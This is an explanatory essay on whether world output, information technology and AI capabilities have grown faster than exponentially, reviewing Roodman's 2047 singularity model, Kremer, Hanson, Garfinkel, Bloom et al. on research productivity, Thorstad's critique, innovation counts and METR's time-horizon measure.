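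## Has the world economy grown faster and faster?

The world economy's growth rate has risen nearly a hundredfold over the past twelve thousand years, but it has not risen over the past fifty. Gross world product, the value of everything people produce in a year, is in one way a better test of acceleration than a list of milestones, because nobody has to choose which events matter. But nobody recorded it for most of history.

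In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) put together a series from 10,000 BC to 2019 for the foundation Open Philanthropy. The table uses his figures and the estimates behind them, along with the economic historian Angus Maddison's totals for 1950 and 1973. All figures are in 1990 dollars.

| Year | World output | Growth since the row above, % a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
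| 10,000 BC | $1.6 billion | – | – |
| AD 1 | $79 billion | 0.04 | 1,800 years |
| 1000 | $120 billion | 0.04 | 1,700 years |
| 1500 | $240 billion | 0.14 | 500 years |
| 1820 | $740 billion | 0.35 | 200 years |
| 1950 | $5.3 trillion | 1.5 | 46 years |
| 1973 | $16 trillion | 4.9 | 14.5 years |
| 2000 | $37 trillion | 3.1 | 23 years |
| 2019 | $74 trillion | 3.7 | 19 years |

The time the world economy takes to double fell from almost two millennia to less than fifteen years, then rose to about twenty. Since 1973, growth has held up better in the world as a whole than in the OECD countries, largely because China and other poorer countries have been catching up. That catch-up growth can't continue indefinitely.

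### Guesses about the distant past

Roodman calculated output in 10,000 BC by multiplying an estimated 4 million people by $400 each, Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. Maddison estimated output per person for only a few early dates, and Roodman assumed that it rose in step with population between them. This is reasonable, since most people lived barely above subsistence until about 1800. But it means that the early output series is mostly a population series converted into dollars.

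The population figures are not much more reliable. Roodman took them from the historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote of their early estimates that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background document for the book *What We Owe the Future*, compares six population datasets and calls the method behind all of them "educated guess-work". In his technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), Roodman notes that published estimates rarely differ by more than 30%, but also that researchers copied and adjusted one another's numbers. One database he uses gives an uncertainty of 25% either way for 1700, 75% for AD 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC.

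Errors of this size have little effect on averages over thousands of years. If 8 million people lived in 10,000 BC instead of 4 million, average population growth up to AD 1 falls only from 0.037% to 0.031% a year. It is therefore fairly certain that growth was far slower before 1500 than after 1800, but much less certain how it changed from one early millennium to the next.

### Why growth would rise with population

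In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer derived a hyperbola from two old ideas. Thomas Malthus had argued that the food supply limits population, and the economist Simon Kuznets had pointed out that a larger population has more potential inventors.

In Kremer's model, output is Ap^α, where A is the level of technology and p is population. The exponent α is less than 1 because land is fixed, so output per person falls as more people share it. Kremer assumes that population grows until output per person falls to a fixed subsistence level. Population is then proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), and its growth rate is 1/(1−α) times that of technology. If α is two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

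Kremer then assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. An idea costs the same to invent whether ten people use it or ten million, and everyone can use it at once. Technology therefore grows at a rate gp, where g is research productivity per person. Combining this with the Malthusian step gives

(dp/dt)/p = gp/(1 − α).

The growth rate of population is proportional to population, which is the simplest form of hyperbolic growth. Von Foerster and his colleagues proposed much the same law in 1960, but Kremer supplied an economic reason for it. Even if each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, so that the growth rate rises only as the two-thirds power of population, population in the model still becomes infinite at a finite date.

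Kremer compared population growth with population size in 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with population growth about 0.52 percentage points faster, and population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth. Von Foerster's curve implies almost the same figure, 0.56. Using three other population histories, Kremer got figures between 0.50 and 0.82.

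Over shorter periods, the relationship between population size and growth can be weak. By Kremer's figures, the world had 50 million people in 1000 BC, and the population was growing by 0.14% a year. By AD 400 it had 190 million people and fourteen more centuries of inventions, but growth was only 0.03% a year. The relationship also disappears for a while around the Mongol conquests and the Black Death. Kremer treats such periods as shocks that average out, and the population did grow about twice as fast from AD 1 to 1600 as in the ten thousand years before.

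### Regions that the sea cut off

Growth could have risen along with population for some other reason. To test whether population was the cause, Kremer used a natural experiment. When the last ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges and almost ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island nearby. If more people produce more ideas, the regions with more land, and so more people at the start, should have advanced further by the time Columbus crossed the Atlantic.

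| Region | Land area, million km² | Population about 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | None | 0 |

The regions rank in the same order by technology as by land area. The Aztecs and Maya had cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The population of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated it. If technology were unrelated to initial population, the four regions still inhabited in 1500 would have a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order.

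This is more persuasive than the regression, because a general speeding up of history can't explain why smaller isolated places fell further behind. But it is a single ranking of a few regions, which also differed in climate, crops and animals. Kremer's equation also predicts the regions' order better than their population densities. To match the Old World's density in 1500, he had to make the effect of population about six times as strong as in his regressions, and the equation still gave the Americas less than a sixth of their estimated density.

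### Roodman's date of 2047

Kremer's equation describes a smooth curve, but a plague or a lucky invention can shift the path of growth for centuries. Roodman wanted a model in which such shocks feed into everything that comes later, and he adapted one from the mathematics of finance. In simplified form, the growth rate of output Y is

sY^B + δ + a random shock,

where δ is a small constant drift. Apart from the drift and the shocks, this is the power law discussed earlier, with r equal to 1 + B, so any B above zero gives a vertical asymptote.

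Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. He then ran the fitted model 10,000 times from 10,000 BC to generate alternative histories. In a smaller batch of twenty runs, output went to infinity by 3000 BC in one and had not done so by AD 5000 in others. The real series mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated ones. When the model starts from output in 2019, output reaches infinity by 2047 in half of the simulated futures, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. The model puts the chance that output never reaches infinity at about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

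That absurdly small number holds only if the model is right. Other selections of data give median dates from 2041 to 2060. When Roodman extended the series back to one million BC, the model gave a 98% chance that humanity would never take off. He suggests that either we were very lucky or the model is substantially incomplete, "which surely it is".

He also tested the model by fitting it to the data up to each date and checking how well it predicted the next figure. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's predictions, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high. The four values since 1990 were all low. The industrial revolution was more abrupt than the model predicted, and recent growth has been slower and steadier than earlier history would suggest.

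The simple curve without shocks implies growth of about 7% in 2020, roughly twice the average of the previous two decades. When growth falls short of the curve, the date of the asymptote moves later. If output has risen by about 3% a year since 2019, the same formula now puts the asymptote at about 2051, four years later than it did seven years ago.

#### Steady growth is an assumption too

Roodman replies to those who find infinity ridiculous that economists get steady growth largely by assuming it. In Robert Solow's standard model, technology improves at a constant rate that the model does not explain. Suppose instead that an economy invests in technology as it does in everything else. It starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If investment doubles every input, output rises to four, because twice the workers and machines are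 also twice as productive. Reinvesting those four units raises each input from two to six, and output to 36.

The inputs go from 1 to 2, 6 and then 42, as the level did in the earlier loop with one-year steps, so they never reach infinity either. Roodman notes that real innovations also take time to adopt.

He reads the result as a sign of instability and doesn't expect infinite output. He thinks growth might speed up enormously, most plausibly through AI, or collapse. When he added natural resources that production uses up, the simulated economy took off and then crashed.

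### One curve or a few jumps?

The economist Robin Hanson offered a rival description in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). He proposed that growth is exponential for very long periods, and then a faster-growing kind of economy starts small inside the old one and takes over. Hanson fitted this model to two million years of output. The figures below come from his preferred version of the model, in a May 2000 revision of the paper.

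| Mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 times |

Hanson's model missed the data by 1.7% on average, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004. The closer fit is not decisive, because Hanson's three modes and two transitions take about eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola takes only two or three. Both fits rely on a series by DeLong (1998), who estimated early output per person from the speed of population growth. Roodman objects that DeLong took this relationship from a period when people were already escaping the limits Malthus described.

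Hanson's model dates industry to 2020 because it makes the change from farming to industry very gradual. In the model, growth should have kept rising towards 11.6% a year, or doubling every 6.3 years, but actual growth has stayed far below that rate. A simpler version, which adds the modes together, gives industry a doubling time of 15 years and needs an additional mode from 1730, doubling every 58 years, to smooth the transition.

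Hanson then estimated that if the next mode sped growth up by as much as one of the earlier ones had, output would double every one to two and a half weeks. A later version of the paper puts the doubling time in days, though Hanson says there that the pattern only "weakly suggests" this. The evidence consists of three earlier speed-ups, one of them from the growth of animal brains to the spread of human hunters. The predicted dates are also uncertain. In his preferred model, the next mode was due in 1976 or 1996, while the simpler version allowed 1963, 2032 or 2066.

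#### What the ancient data can't settle

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel tested the claim that the growth rate rose more or less steadily with the size of the economy from the start of farming to the twentieth century. He concluded that the early data are too poor to distinguish such a steady rise from a few separate jumps.

A plausible error in just one of Kremer's population estimates could turn acceleration into a slowdown. His figures give growth of 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and 0.061% from then until 1500, which looks like acceleration well before industrialization. But if 255 million people were alive in AD 1 instead of 170 million, growth was 0.042% a year before AD 1 and 0.034% after it. The higher population is 50% more than Kremer's estimate, well within the 75% uncertainty for that date.

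Roodman checked whether errors in the early figures affected his result. Raising or lowering all of them by their full uncertainty moved the median date only to 2043 or 2050. But because this shifts the figures in the same direction, it doesn't test whether separate errors could make a few jumps look like a smooth curve.

In the comments on the post, Roodman agreed that acceleration may have come in episodes, all of which may be over. He was impressed by the radiocarbon evidence Garfinkel had collected, which suggests that farming brought distinct accelerations in different regions. But he objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B is exactly 1, the value Kremer found for population, even though any B above zero gives an asymptote. He also pointed out that if each of Hanson's jumps came sooner and was faster than the last, the series would also end in a singularity.

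That is true, but the two pictures support different forecasts. If growth follows one curve, today's slow growth is a departure from it, and we can at least use the curve to date what happens if growth returns to it. If growth comes in jumps, steady growth between them is normal, and we can't tell from the past alone whether another is coming. Garfinkel leaned towards a messier picture than Hanson's exponentials, in which growth in each era was irregular but stayed below a rough upper limit.

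### Why the acceleration stopped

In Kremer's simple model, births respond at once to any increase in output. In his fuller version, people can reproduce only so fast, so as ideas arrive more quickly, output grows faster than population and people become richer. Above a certain income they start having fewer children, and population growth falls.

The loop broke at this link because families stopped having more children as output rose, and some of those children would have become inventors. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a post by one of Roodman's colleagues, explains that when new ideas have diminishing returns, population must grow exponentially just to keep economic growth exponential. Growth becomes super-exponential if more output also leads to more people. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses the same theory to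 explain both the acceleration over ten thousand years and the steady growth of output per person in the leading economies over the past 150 years.

American output per person has grown by a fairly constant 1.7% a year since 1820, even though population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. If growth in output per person depends on population, as this account holds, we might expect it to have slowed. Rich countries have put a rising share of their people into research, which probably helped to keep it going, but that share can't rise forever. Roodman considers steady growth harder to explain than accelerating growth.

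### Could machines restart the loop?

Raising and training a scientist takes at least about twenty-five years, however much money is spent, but a company with enough chips can start another thousand copies of an AI system in an afternoon. If such systems can do research as well as people, economic output can again be turned into more researchers, and much faster than it was through births. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* similarly argues that doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in fertility, unless machines can substitute for human labour.

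Davidson defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year, at which output doubles every 2.6 years. Several recent models show how AI might cause such growth. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy in which data lets firms automate more tasks. If only data accumulates, or only machines and buildings, growth stays finite. When both accumulate, they reinforce each other. Machines take over more of production, workers matter less and less, and output goes to infinity in finite time.

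*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) focuses on research itself, and its argument is close to Kremer's. More efficient software lets the same computers run more AI workers, which acts like population growth, as in the models Ord describes. Without these efficiency gains, making each researcher more capable isn't enough, because the number of researchers stays fixed while ideas get harder to find. Even with them, efficiency has to at least double each time total research effort doubles. Otherwise each round of progress adds less research effort than the next round needs, and growth slows.

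### Work that machines can't speed up

Suppose a drug project takes 100 days, 90 for analysis and 10 for growing cells. If AI makes the analysis instantaneous, the project takes 10 days, a tenfold speedup, and no further improvement in the AI will shorten it.

Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who argued that sectors where productivity hardly rises take up a growing share of spending. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews how recent work applies it to AI. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found in 2017 that automated research could in principle produce a singularity, but that hard-to-improve sectors keep growth bounded. Charles Jones reached similar conclusions about "weak links" in 2025 and 2026, as did he and Christopher Tonetti in a 2026 model that automates the production of both goods and ideas. But a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues allows a singularity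 despite bottlenecks, if automation spreads to the remaining tasks quickly enough.

In the drug project, if robots cut the cell work from 10 days to one, the project's maximum speed rises from ten times the original to a hundred times. If they cut it to a tenth of a day, the maximum rises to a thousand times. Bottlenecks therefore stop growth only if some of them remain hard to automate for a long time.

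Such tasks are most likely to be physical. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds physical bottlenecks to a growth model in which computers can do people's work. If computing power is limited, people keep some jobs simply because automating them costs too much. If it grows without limit, people keep jobs only if at least one essential physical task can't be automated at any finite cost. That condition is hard to meet in the long run, but chip factories still take years to build, and explosive growth would need a great many of them.

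In a 2023 review, *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu weighed nine objections of this kind, including regulation and production bottlenecks. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They found explosive growth plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but did not think anyone could yet be highly confident of it.

Physics also limits growth, though the limit may be distant. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, estimates that thermodynamic limits will end growth in less than 400 years, or about 26 years after the invention of a superintelligence if it sets off explosive growth. The estimate is speculative, but even if it is right, output growing at 30% a year would increase about 900-fold in those 26 years.

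#### What the growth figures show so far

The economist William Nordhaus proposed looking for early signs of a singularity. If computers and software can readily replace other inputs, capital's share of income should keep rising and productivity growth should speed up. Kendiukhov notes that the tests Nordhaus published in 2015 suggested a singularity was not near. Those tests used data from long before AI systems could do much research, so they are better evidence about computers in general than about AI today.

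World growth doesn't yet show an acceleration either. Xinhua reported a projection of 3.2% for 2026, a rate at which output doubles in 22 years. Roodman's original curve would require almost 9%.

This is good evidence that an explosion hasn't begun in the economy as a whole, but weak evidence that none is coming. Suppose a fully automated sector makes up 1% of the economy and doubles every 18 months, while everything else grows by 3% a year. At first it adds about half a percentage point to world growth, which would be easy to miss. Five years later it makes up 8% of the economy and adds nearly five points. But Hanson observes that many things grow much faster than the economy while they are small, and that nearly all of them slow down before they change its growth rate.

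## Have technologies improved faster than exponentially, or do their curves flatten?

Computing has grown much faster than the economy for a century and is the best evidence that a technology's doubling time can keep shrinking. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested this claim on six performance records, five of which begin in the nineteenth century.

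### Six records of information technology

The data, which Koh and Magee published in 2006, cover the storage of information, its transmission, and calculation. For each task, one record tracks raw performance, such as the number of bits that fit into a cubic centimetre, and another tracks performance per dollar, adjusted for inflation. Each record covers several kinds of machine. The calculation records run from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip. The records include only machines that beat all earlier ones, so recorded performance never falls.

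Koh and Magee had fitted a straight line to each record on a logarithmic scale, which assumes a constant doubling time. Nagy and colleagues instead fitted the power law described earlier, dA/dt = kA^r, and estimated r from the data. Under this law, the doubling time is constant when r is 1 and otherwise changes by the same amount every year. When r is above 1, it falls until it reaches zero at the vertical asymptote.

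In all six records, r was above 1 by more than chance would explain. This is strong evidence against a single exponential, but much weaker evidence that growth keeps speeding up. Nagy and colleagues also tried Kurzweil's doubly exponential curve and a pair of exponentials joined at the best-fitting date. They compared the curves using a score that improves with a closer fit and worsens with extra parameters. The pair of exponentials scored better than the power law on five of the six records, and the doubly exponential curve scored worse than the power law on four, but the differences were too small to establish which curve was best.

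The pair of exponentials is important because it can describe a technology that sped up without growing super-exponentially. If a technology doubled every ten years until 1945 and every two years after that, a single exponential would fit it badly, yet its doubling time would have shrunk only once. Nordhaus found such a break around the Second World War in his figures for computing speed. Nagy and colleagues don't treat their break dates as real technological revolutions. They also expect the pair of exponentials to predict badly, because a trend that has changed once can change again.

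The curves are nearly the same over the years with data but diverge widely afterwards. For example, a hypothetical technology might have had a doubling time of three years in 1950 and two years in 2000.

| Year | Power law | Doubly exponential | Two exponentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 3 years | 3 years | 3 years |
| 2000 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2050 | 1 year | 1.3 years | 2 years |
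| 2100 | 0 (asymptote) | 0.9 years | 2 years |

Even if the power law is right, a 10% error in one measurement can move the date of its asymptote by decades. If the true doubling time in 2000 was 2.2 years, the asymptote moves from 2100 to about 2138, and if it was 1.8 years, it moves to 2075. Nagy and colleagues calculated a date for each of their six records and concluded that the uncertainties were much too large for the dates to be useful.

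### Did the doubling times go on shrinking?

Around 2000, computing seemed to be speeding up. *What Next?*, a 1999 list of research goals for information technology, found that progress "seems to be accelerating", and Kurzweil estimated that computing per dollar was doubling every year by 2001. But his later figures show a doubling every 16 months from 2005 to 2023, so the doubling time has not kept falling as the power law would require.

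Transistor counts have grown more steadily. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives 3,500 transistors for the best chips of 1972 and 114 billion for those of 2022. That is about 25 doublings in 50 years, which matches the two-year doubling time Moore set out in 1975. In 1965 he had put it at one year, so the doubling time lengthened in the first decade and then stayed the same for half a century.

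These counts now overstate the progress in density, because manufacturers join chips together and count the transistors on all of them. Nvidia's H100 processor of 2022 has 80 billion transistors on one chip. Its Rubin processor of 2026 has 336 billion on two chips, each about as large as factories can print. The total has quadrupled in four years, as Moore's law predicts, but the number on each chip has only doubled. This suggests that the doubling time for density has grown to nearly four years, though the evidence comes from one company's products.

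### Why early data can't locate a ceiling

Skeptics object to extending any of these curves. They argue that a technology's performance usually follows an S-shaped path and that people mistake the lower half for an exponential. The next table compares an exponential that doubles every two years with two logistic curves that start at the same level and initially grow at almost the same rate.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 10,000 |
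|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6.6 | 10 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 13.3 | 100 | 91 | 99 |
| 19.9 | 1,000 | 500 | 909 |
| 26.6 | 10,000 | 909 | 5,000 |

The exponential is only about 1% above the curve with the lower ceiling at a level of 10, and about 10% above it at a level of 100. Few records of technology are accurate enough to show a gap this small. The slowdown in growth is also hard to detect, since by year 13 the lower curve's doubling time has lengthened only from 24 months to about 26. Yet the forecasts for year 27 differ by a factor of eleven.

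The same difficulty applies to claims that a technology is levelling off. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* argues that S-curves can fit short stretches of a noisy exponential but not longer periods. One of its examples is optical lithography, which uses light to print patterns on chips. A 1995 study by Henderson found that an apparent flattening in the technology's performance had not lasted.

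### When one technology takes over from another

Kurzweil accepts that the curves of single technologies flatten, but he argues that a new technology takes over each time, so the envelope, meaning the best performance available from any technology, keeps rising. *Watching the Law of Accelerating Returns* (2007) extends this argument from computing to technology as a whole.

Successors alone don't guarantee a steady pace, however. Suppose each new technology raises the ceiling a hundredfold. If one arrives every 13 years or so, the envelope doubles every two years on average. If they arrive at ever shorter intervals, it grows faster than exponentially. If each one takes longer to arrive than the last, or raises the ceiling by less, progress slows even if engineers never run out of new technologies.

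Computing is the best example for Kurzweil's argument. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and integrated circuits then replaced separate transistors. By his figures, the doubling time for computing per dollar fell from three years to two during this period, and later to one, which means computing improved faster than exponentially.

But nothing has replaced the integrated circuit in the sixty years since. Nearly all the progress has come from improving it, mostly by making transistors smaller. Kurzweil expected this shrinking to end by 2019 and another method to take over. Instead, manufacturers have kept shrinking transistors, though more slowly, and have begun to join chips together. The history of computing therefore supports his reply for the first two-thirds of the twentieth century, but there has been little chance to test it since.

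The envelope of successive technologies keeps rising only if the next technology is worth its cost as well as better performing. Concorde flew faster than ordinary jets, but few airlines bought it, and airliners today are no faster than in the 1960s.

New methods don't always help, either. According to figures Thorstad cites, the number of new medicines that American regulators approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. It halved about every nine years, even though chemists learned to screen compounds automatically and biologists learned to sequence genes in the same period. Stricter safety tests probably explain part of the fall. Still, anyone who judged technology by computers alone would miss cases like this, and people tend to choose computers because their curve kept rising.

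### The rising cost of each doubling

A steady curve can also hide a growing effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divide growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

Research productivity is constant if a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology improving by the same percentage each year. The density of computer chips kept doubling every two years, but the number of researchers needed to achieve this rose more than 18-fold from the early 1970s. Research productivity for chips therefore fell by about 6.8% a year, halving every ten years.

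At that rate, the industry must double its research effort every decade to keep improving chips by the same percentage each year. To cut the doubling time from two years to one within a decade, it would have to quadruple its effort, and probably more, since faster progress would use up the easier ideas sooner. Bloom and colleagues suggest that something like this has already happened, and that research productivity in chips fell so fast partly because research on them grew so fast.

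They also found that research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for treatments of cancer and heart disease. It fell in more than 85% of the companies they examined.

They also tested a reply much like Kurzweil's, that each field may run down, from steam to electricity to semiconductors, while new fields keep progress going as a whole. If so, a constant number of researchers should sustain growth in the whole economy. They compared American research effort with growth in total factor productivity, the part of output that extra workers and machines don't explain. Since the 1930s research effort had risen 23-fold, while productivity growth had fallen by a little under half. Research productivity had therefore fallen by a factor of 41. New fields kept appearing but didn't prevent the decline.

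The American figures leave out research done abroad, though Bloom and colleagues doubt that including it would change the result. The blog Nintil cites a 2020 follow-up by Böing and Hünermund that used the same method and found the same pattern outside the United States.

#### Is an exponential the right standard?

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment from a Washington think tank, objects that it is odd to expect exponential growth. Each doubling of chip density adds far more transistors than the last, so it is not surprising that each takes more people. From 1971 to 2014, density rose roughly three-millionfold and research effort rose 18-fold, so the density each researcher added per year rose more than 100,000-fold.

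Bloom and colleagues largely concede the point. They define an idea as something that raises productivity by a constant percentage, and write that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" This is the problem of units again, but it doesn't weaken their result here, because the strongest claim of acceleration is about percentage growth, and even constant percentage growth has needed a rapidly growing number of researchers.

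Production may matter as much as research to how fast a technology improves. Scientific American describes a 2013 study by Farmer, Trancik and others that compared steady exponential improvement over time with Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. Across many industries, the two predicted costs a few decades ahead almost equally well. The political scientist Devendra Sahal had explained why in 1979. The two laws are equivalent if production grows exponentially, as it does for a wide range of products.

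Moore's law, under which costs fall exponentially with time, and Wright's law, under which they fall with total production, give different forecasts when growth in production slows. Suppose costs fall by 20% with each doubling of total production. If production doubles every two years, costs halve about every six years. If it doubles every ten years, they take 31 years to halve. Under Wright's law, a technology improves exponentially because people keep making exponentially more of it, which can't go on forever.

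### Thorstad's case against the singularity

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, uses these findings to argue against an intelligence explosion. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting any fish back. The easiest fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. He argues that this difficulty comes from the problem rather than the researcher, so AI systems doing research would face it too. Over many rounds of self-improvement, even small declines in research productivity would add up to a large one.

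Thorstad's most specific target is an argument in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom supposes that an AI system's capacity doubles every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law and software progress, while the effort that goes into improving it stays constant. Each additional unit of capacity then takes less effort than the one before. If the system takes over its own design, the effort rises with its capacity and growth becomes hyperbolic. In Bostrom's example, intelligence goes to infinity after 18 months. Thorstad replies that the effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold instead of staying constant.

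That correction is valid but smaller than it sounds. A three-millionfold rise in density is about 21 doublings, while an 18-fold rise in effort is about four, so each doubling of density raised the effort needed for the next by about a fifth of a doubling. In the notation used earlier for AI research, where r = 1 + λ − β, this makes β about 0.2 if λ is 1. If machines did all the research, and twice the computing power gave twice the research, r would be about 1.8. That is well above 1, so growth would still be singular until something else stopped it. Allowing for duplicated work lowers λ and β together and leaves r above 1.

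Falling research productivity alone therefore does not rule out an explosion. Thorstad himself notes that the growth models of Davidson and Roodman already include this decline. An explosion depends on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty of research, which it might if AI systems did the work.

Thorstad also doubts that intelligence rises in proportion to computing power. Transistor counts rose 33-millionfold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a 2022 study by Thompson and colleagues, which found that performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling improved only linearly as computing power grew exponentially.

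If research ability also rises only in a straight line while computing power grows exponentially, each doubling of computing power adds a fixed amount of ability. The difficulty rises by about 15% per doubling, so it eventually outgrows ability. But the evidence that ability rises only in a straight line is mixed. As with the chess programs discussed earlier, a rating that rises in a straight line means that the odds of winning grow exponentially. And twice as many computers can run twice as many AI researchers, even if none of them is any cleverer.

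Thorstad also points to bottlenecks such as chip factories, and to the physical limits of smaller transistors. He argues that growth as extraordinary as an intelligence explosion needs extraordinary evidence, and that defenders of the idea haven't supplied it, though he doesn't argue that such an explosion is impossible. He seems to be right about Moore's law, because a trend that people sustained with ever more effort can't show what would happen if machines supplied the effort.

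### Innovations per person

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist who worked for the US Navy, looked for a slowdown in technology as a whole. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, Huebner (2005) counted 7,198 events since the end of the Middle Ages in *The History of Science and Technology*, a reference book by Bunch and Hellemans. He divided the number of events each year by the world's population and fitted a modified bell curve to the result. The curve peaked in 1873, and American patents per head peaked in 1916.

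Huebner concluded that technology was approaching an economic limit, beyond which further inventions would not be worth their cost. He estimated that the world had come 85% of the way by 2004 and would reach 95% in 2038. Adler (2005), in *Entering a dark age of innovation*, reports that Huebner compared technology to a tree whose trunk and main branches people have already found, leaving mostly twigs and leaves.

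By 2005, the rate had fallen to seven important developments a year per billion people, about the same as in 1600. But the population was more than ten times larger, so the total had risen from about 4 developments a year to about 45. Huebner acknowledges that the twentieth century produced more innovations than the nineteenth, so his peak applies only to innovations per person.

He also assumed that without a limit, the number of innovations per person should rise exponentially, so he took its fall as evidence of a limit. But if each innovation improves technology by a fixed percentage, as Bloom and colleagues assume, a constant number of innovations a year is enough for exponential growth. The number per person would then fall as the population grew, even without a limit.

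World population is also a doubtful denominator. Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, argued that the people who produce innovations make up a shrinking share of it. Population grew fastest in poor countries, where few people had the chance to become inventors, so innovations per person could fall even if each inventor was as productive as before. Huebner saw this problem, which is one reason he also counted American patents.

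#### Smart's criticism

John Smart, the president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, criticized both counts. According to Bailey's *Creative Accounting* (2005), Smart found that American patents per head had returned to 95% of their early peak in newer data, compared with 75% in Huebner's figures, which end in 1999. This undermines the idea of a steady decline, but it isn't evidence of acceleration, because patents per head were still slightly lower than ninety years earlier. Changes in patent law and corporate habits also affect the numbers.

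Smart's more interesting objection is that people no longer notice much of the innovation around them. A historian might list the car only once, even though the technology under the bonnet of a Toyota Prius is very different from a Model T's. Smart thinks more and more progress happens unnoticed like this, inside computers and automated design. Huebner answered that a development is probably minor if the people who chronicle technology can't notice it.

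Smart may well be right that Huebner's list misses many innovations, but that doesn't show that the missing ones are arriving faster and faster. Neither man can settle this with a list, but hidden innovations should still have visible effects, such as cheaper goods or higher output per worker. If they were accelerating, productivity growth ought to have risen, and in the American figures it has not.

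A much larger count, by Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026) in *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, used language models to extract 54,079 innovations from English Wikipedia. It ends in 1999 because Wikipedia may not yet fully cover later innovations. Worldwide, innovations per head rose enormously over the very long run. In the United States they rose steadily for two centuries, continuing past both of Huebner's peaks. In Britain they have stagnated since the first Industrial Revolution, and in Germany and France they fell after the Second World War.

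Buera and colleagues' results support Modis's point about the denominator. For the past three centuries, one or two countries with less than a tenth of the world's people have produced half of its innovations. But the rise they find over time deserves some caution, because Wikipedia's writers probably know recent technology better than old. They checked their counts against patents and found that the two agreed well across countries, but only for recent decades, so the check can't show whether the counts favor recent centuries over earlier ones.

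### From single technologies to technology as a whole

Many single technologies have improved exponentially for decades. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* calls such trends "surprisingly common". Information technology has improved faster than exponentially, since its doubling times were shorter in the late twentieth century than in the nineteenth. These curves alone, however, can't give a growth rate for technology as a whole, because that also depends on how the technologies combine.

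Suppose one technology improves by 3% a year and another by 41%, the pace of Moore's law. If both start at the same level, their combined performance grows by 22% in the first year and by about 40% a year after a decade, because the faster technology soon makes up nearly all of the total. The total seems to accelerate although neither technology does, and its growth rate can never exceed 41%.

If a job needs both technologies and at first spends half its time on each, it speeds up by 19% in the first year but by only 4% a year after a decade, because the technology that improves more slowly now takes up nearly all the time. The same two exponential trends can therefore make technology as a whole appear to speed up or slow down.

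Between the early 1970s and 2014, chips became millions of times denser, but American productivity growth recovered only for a while in the 1990s and then fell back.

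## Are AI capabilities now growing faster than exponentially?

AI systems have improved faster since about 2024 than before, but nobody can yet tell whether the pace of improvement rose once or is still rising. Most of the debate is about time horizons, a measure that the Berkeley research nonprofit METR introduced in March 2025.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR gives skilled professionals and AI systems the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the professionals' times on successful attempts, or an estimate where METR has no reliable times. Each AI system attempts every task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits a logistic curve to each system's results, which gives its chance of success at any task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance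 is 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter, because systems succeed more often at shorter tasks.

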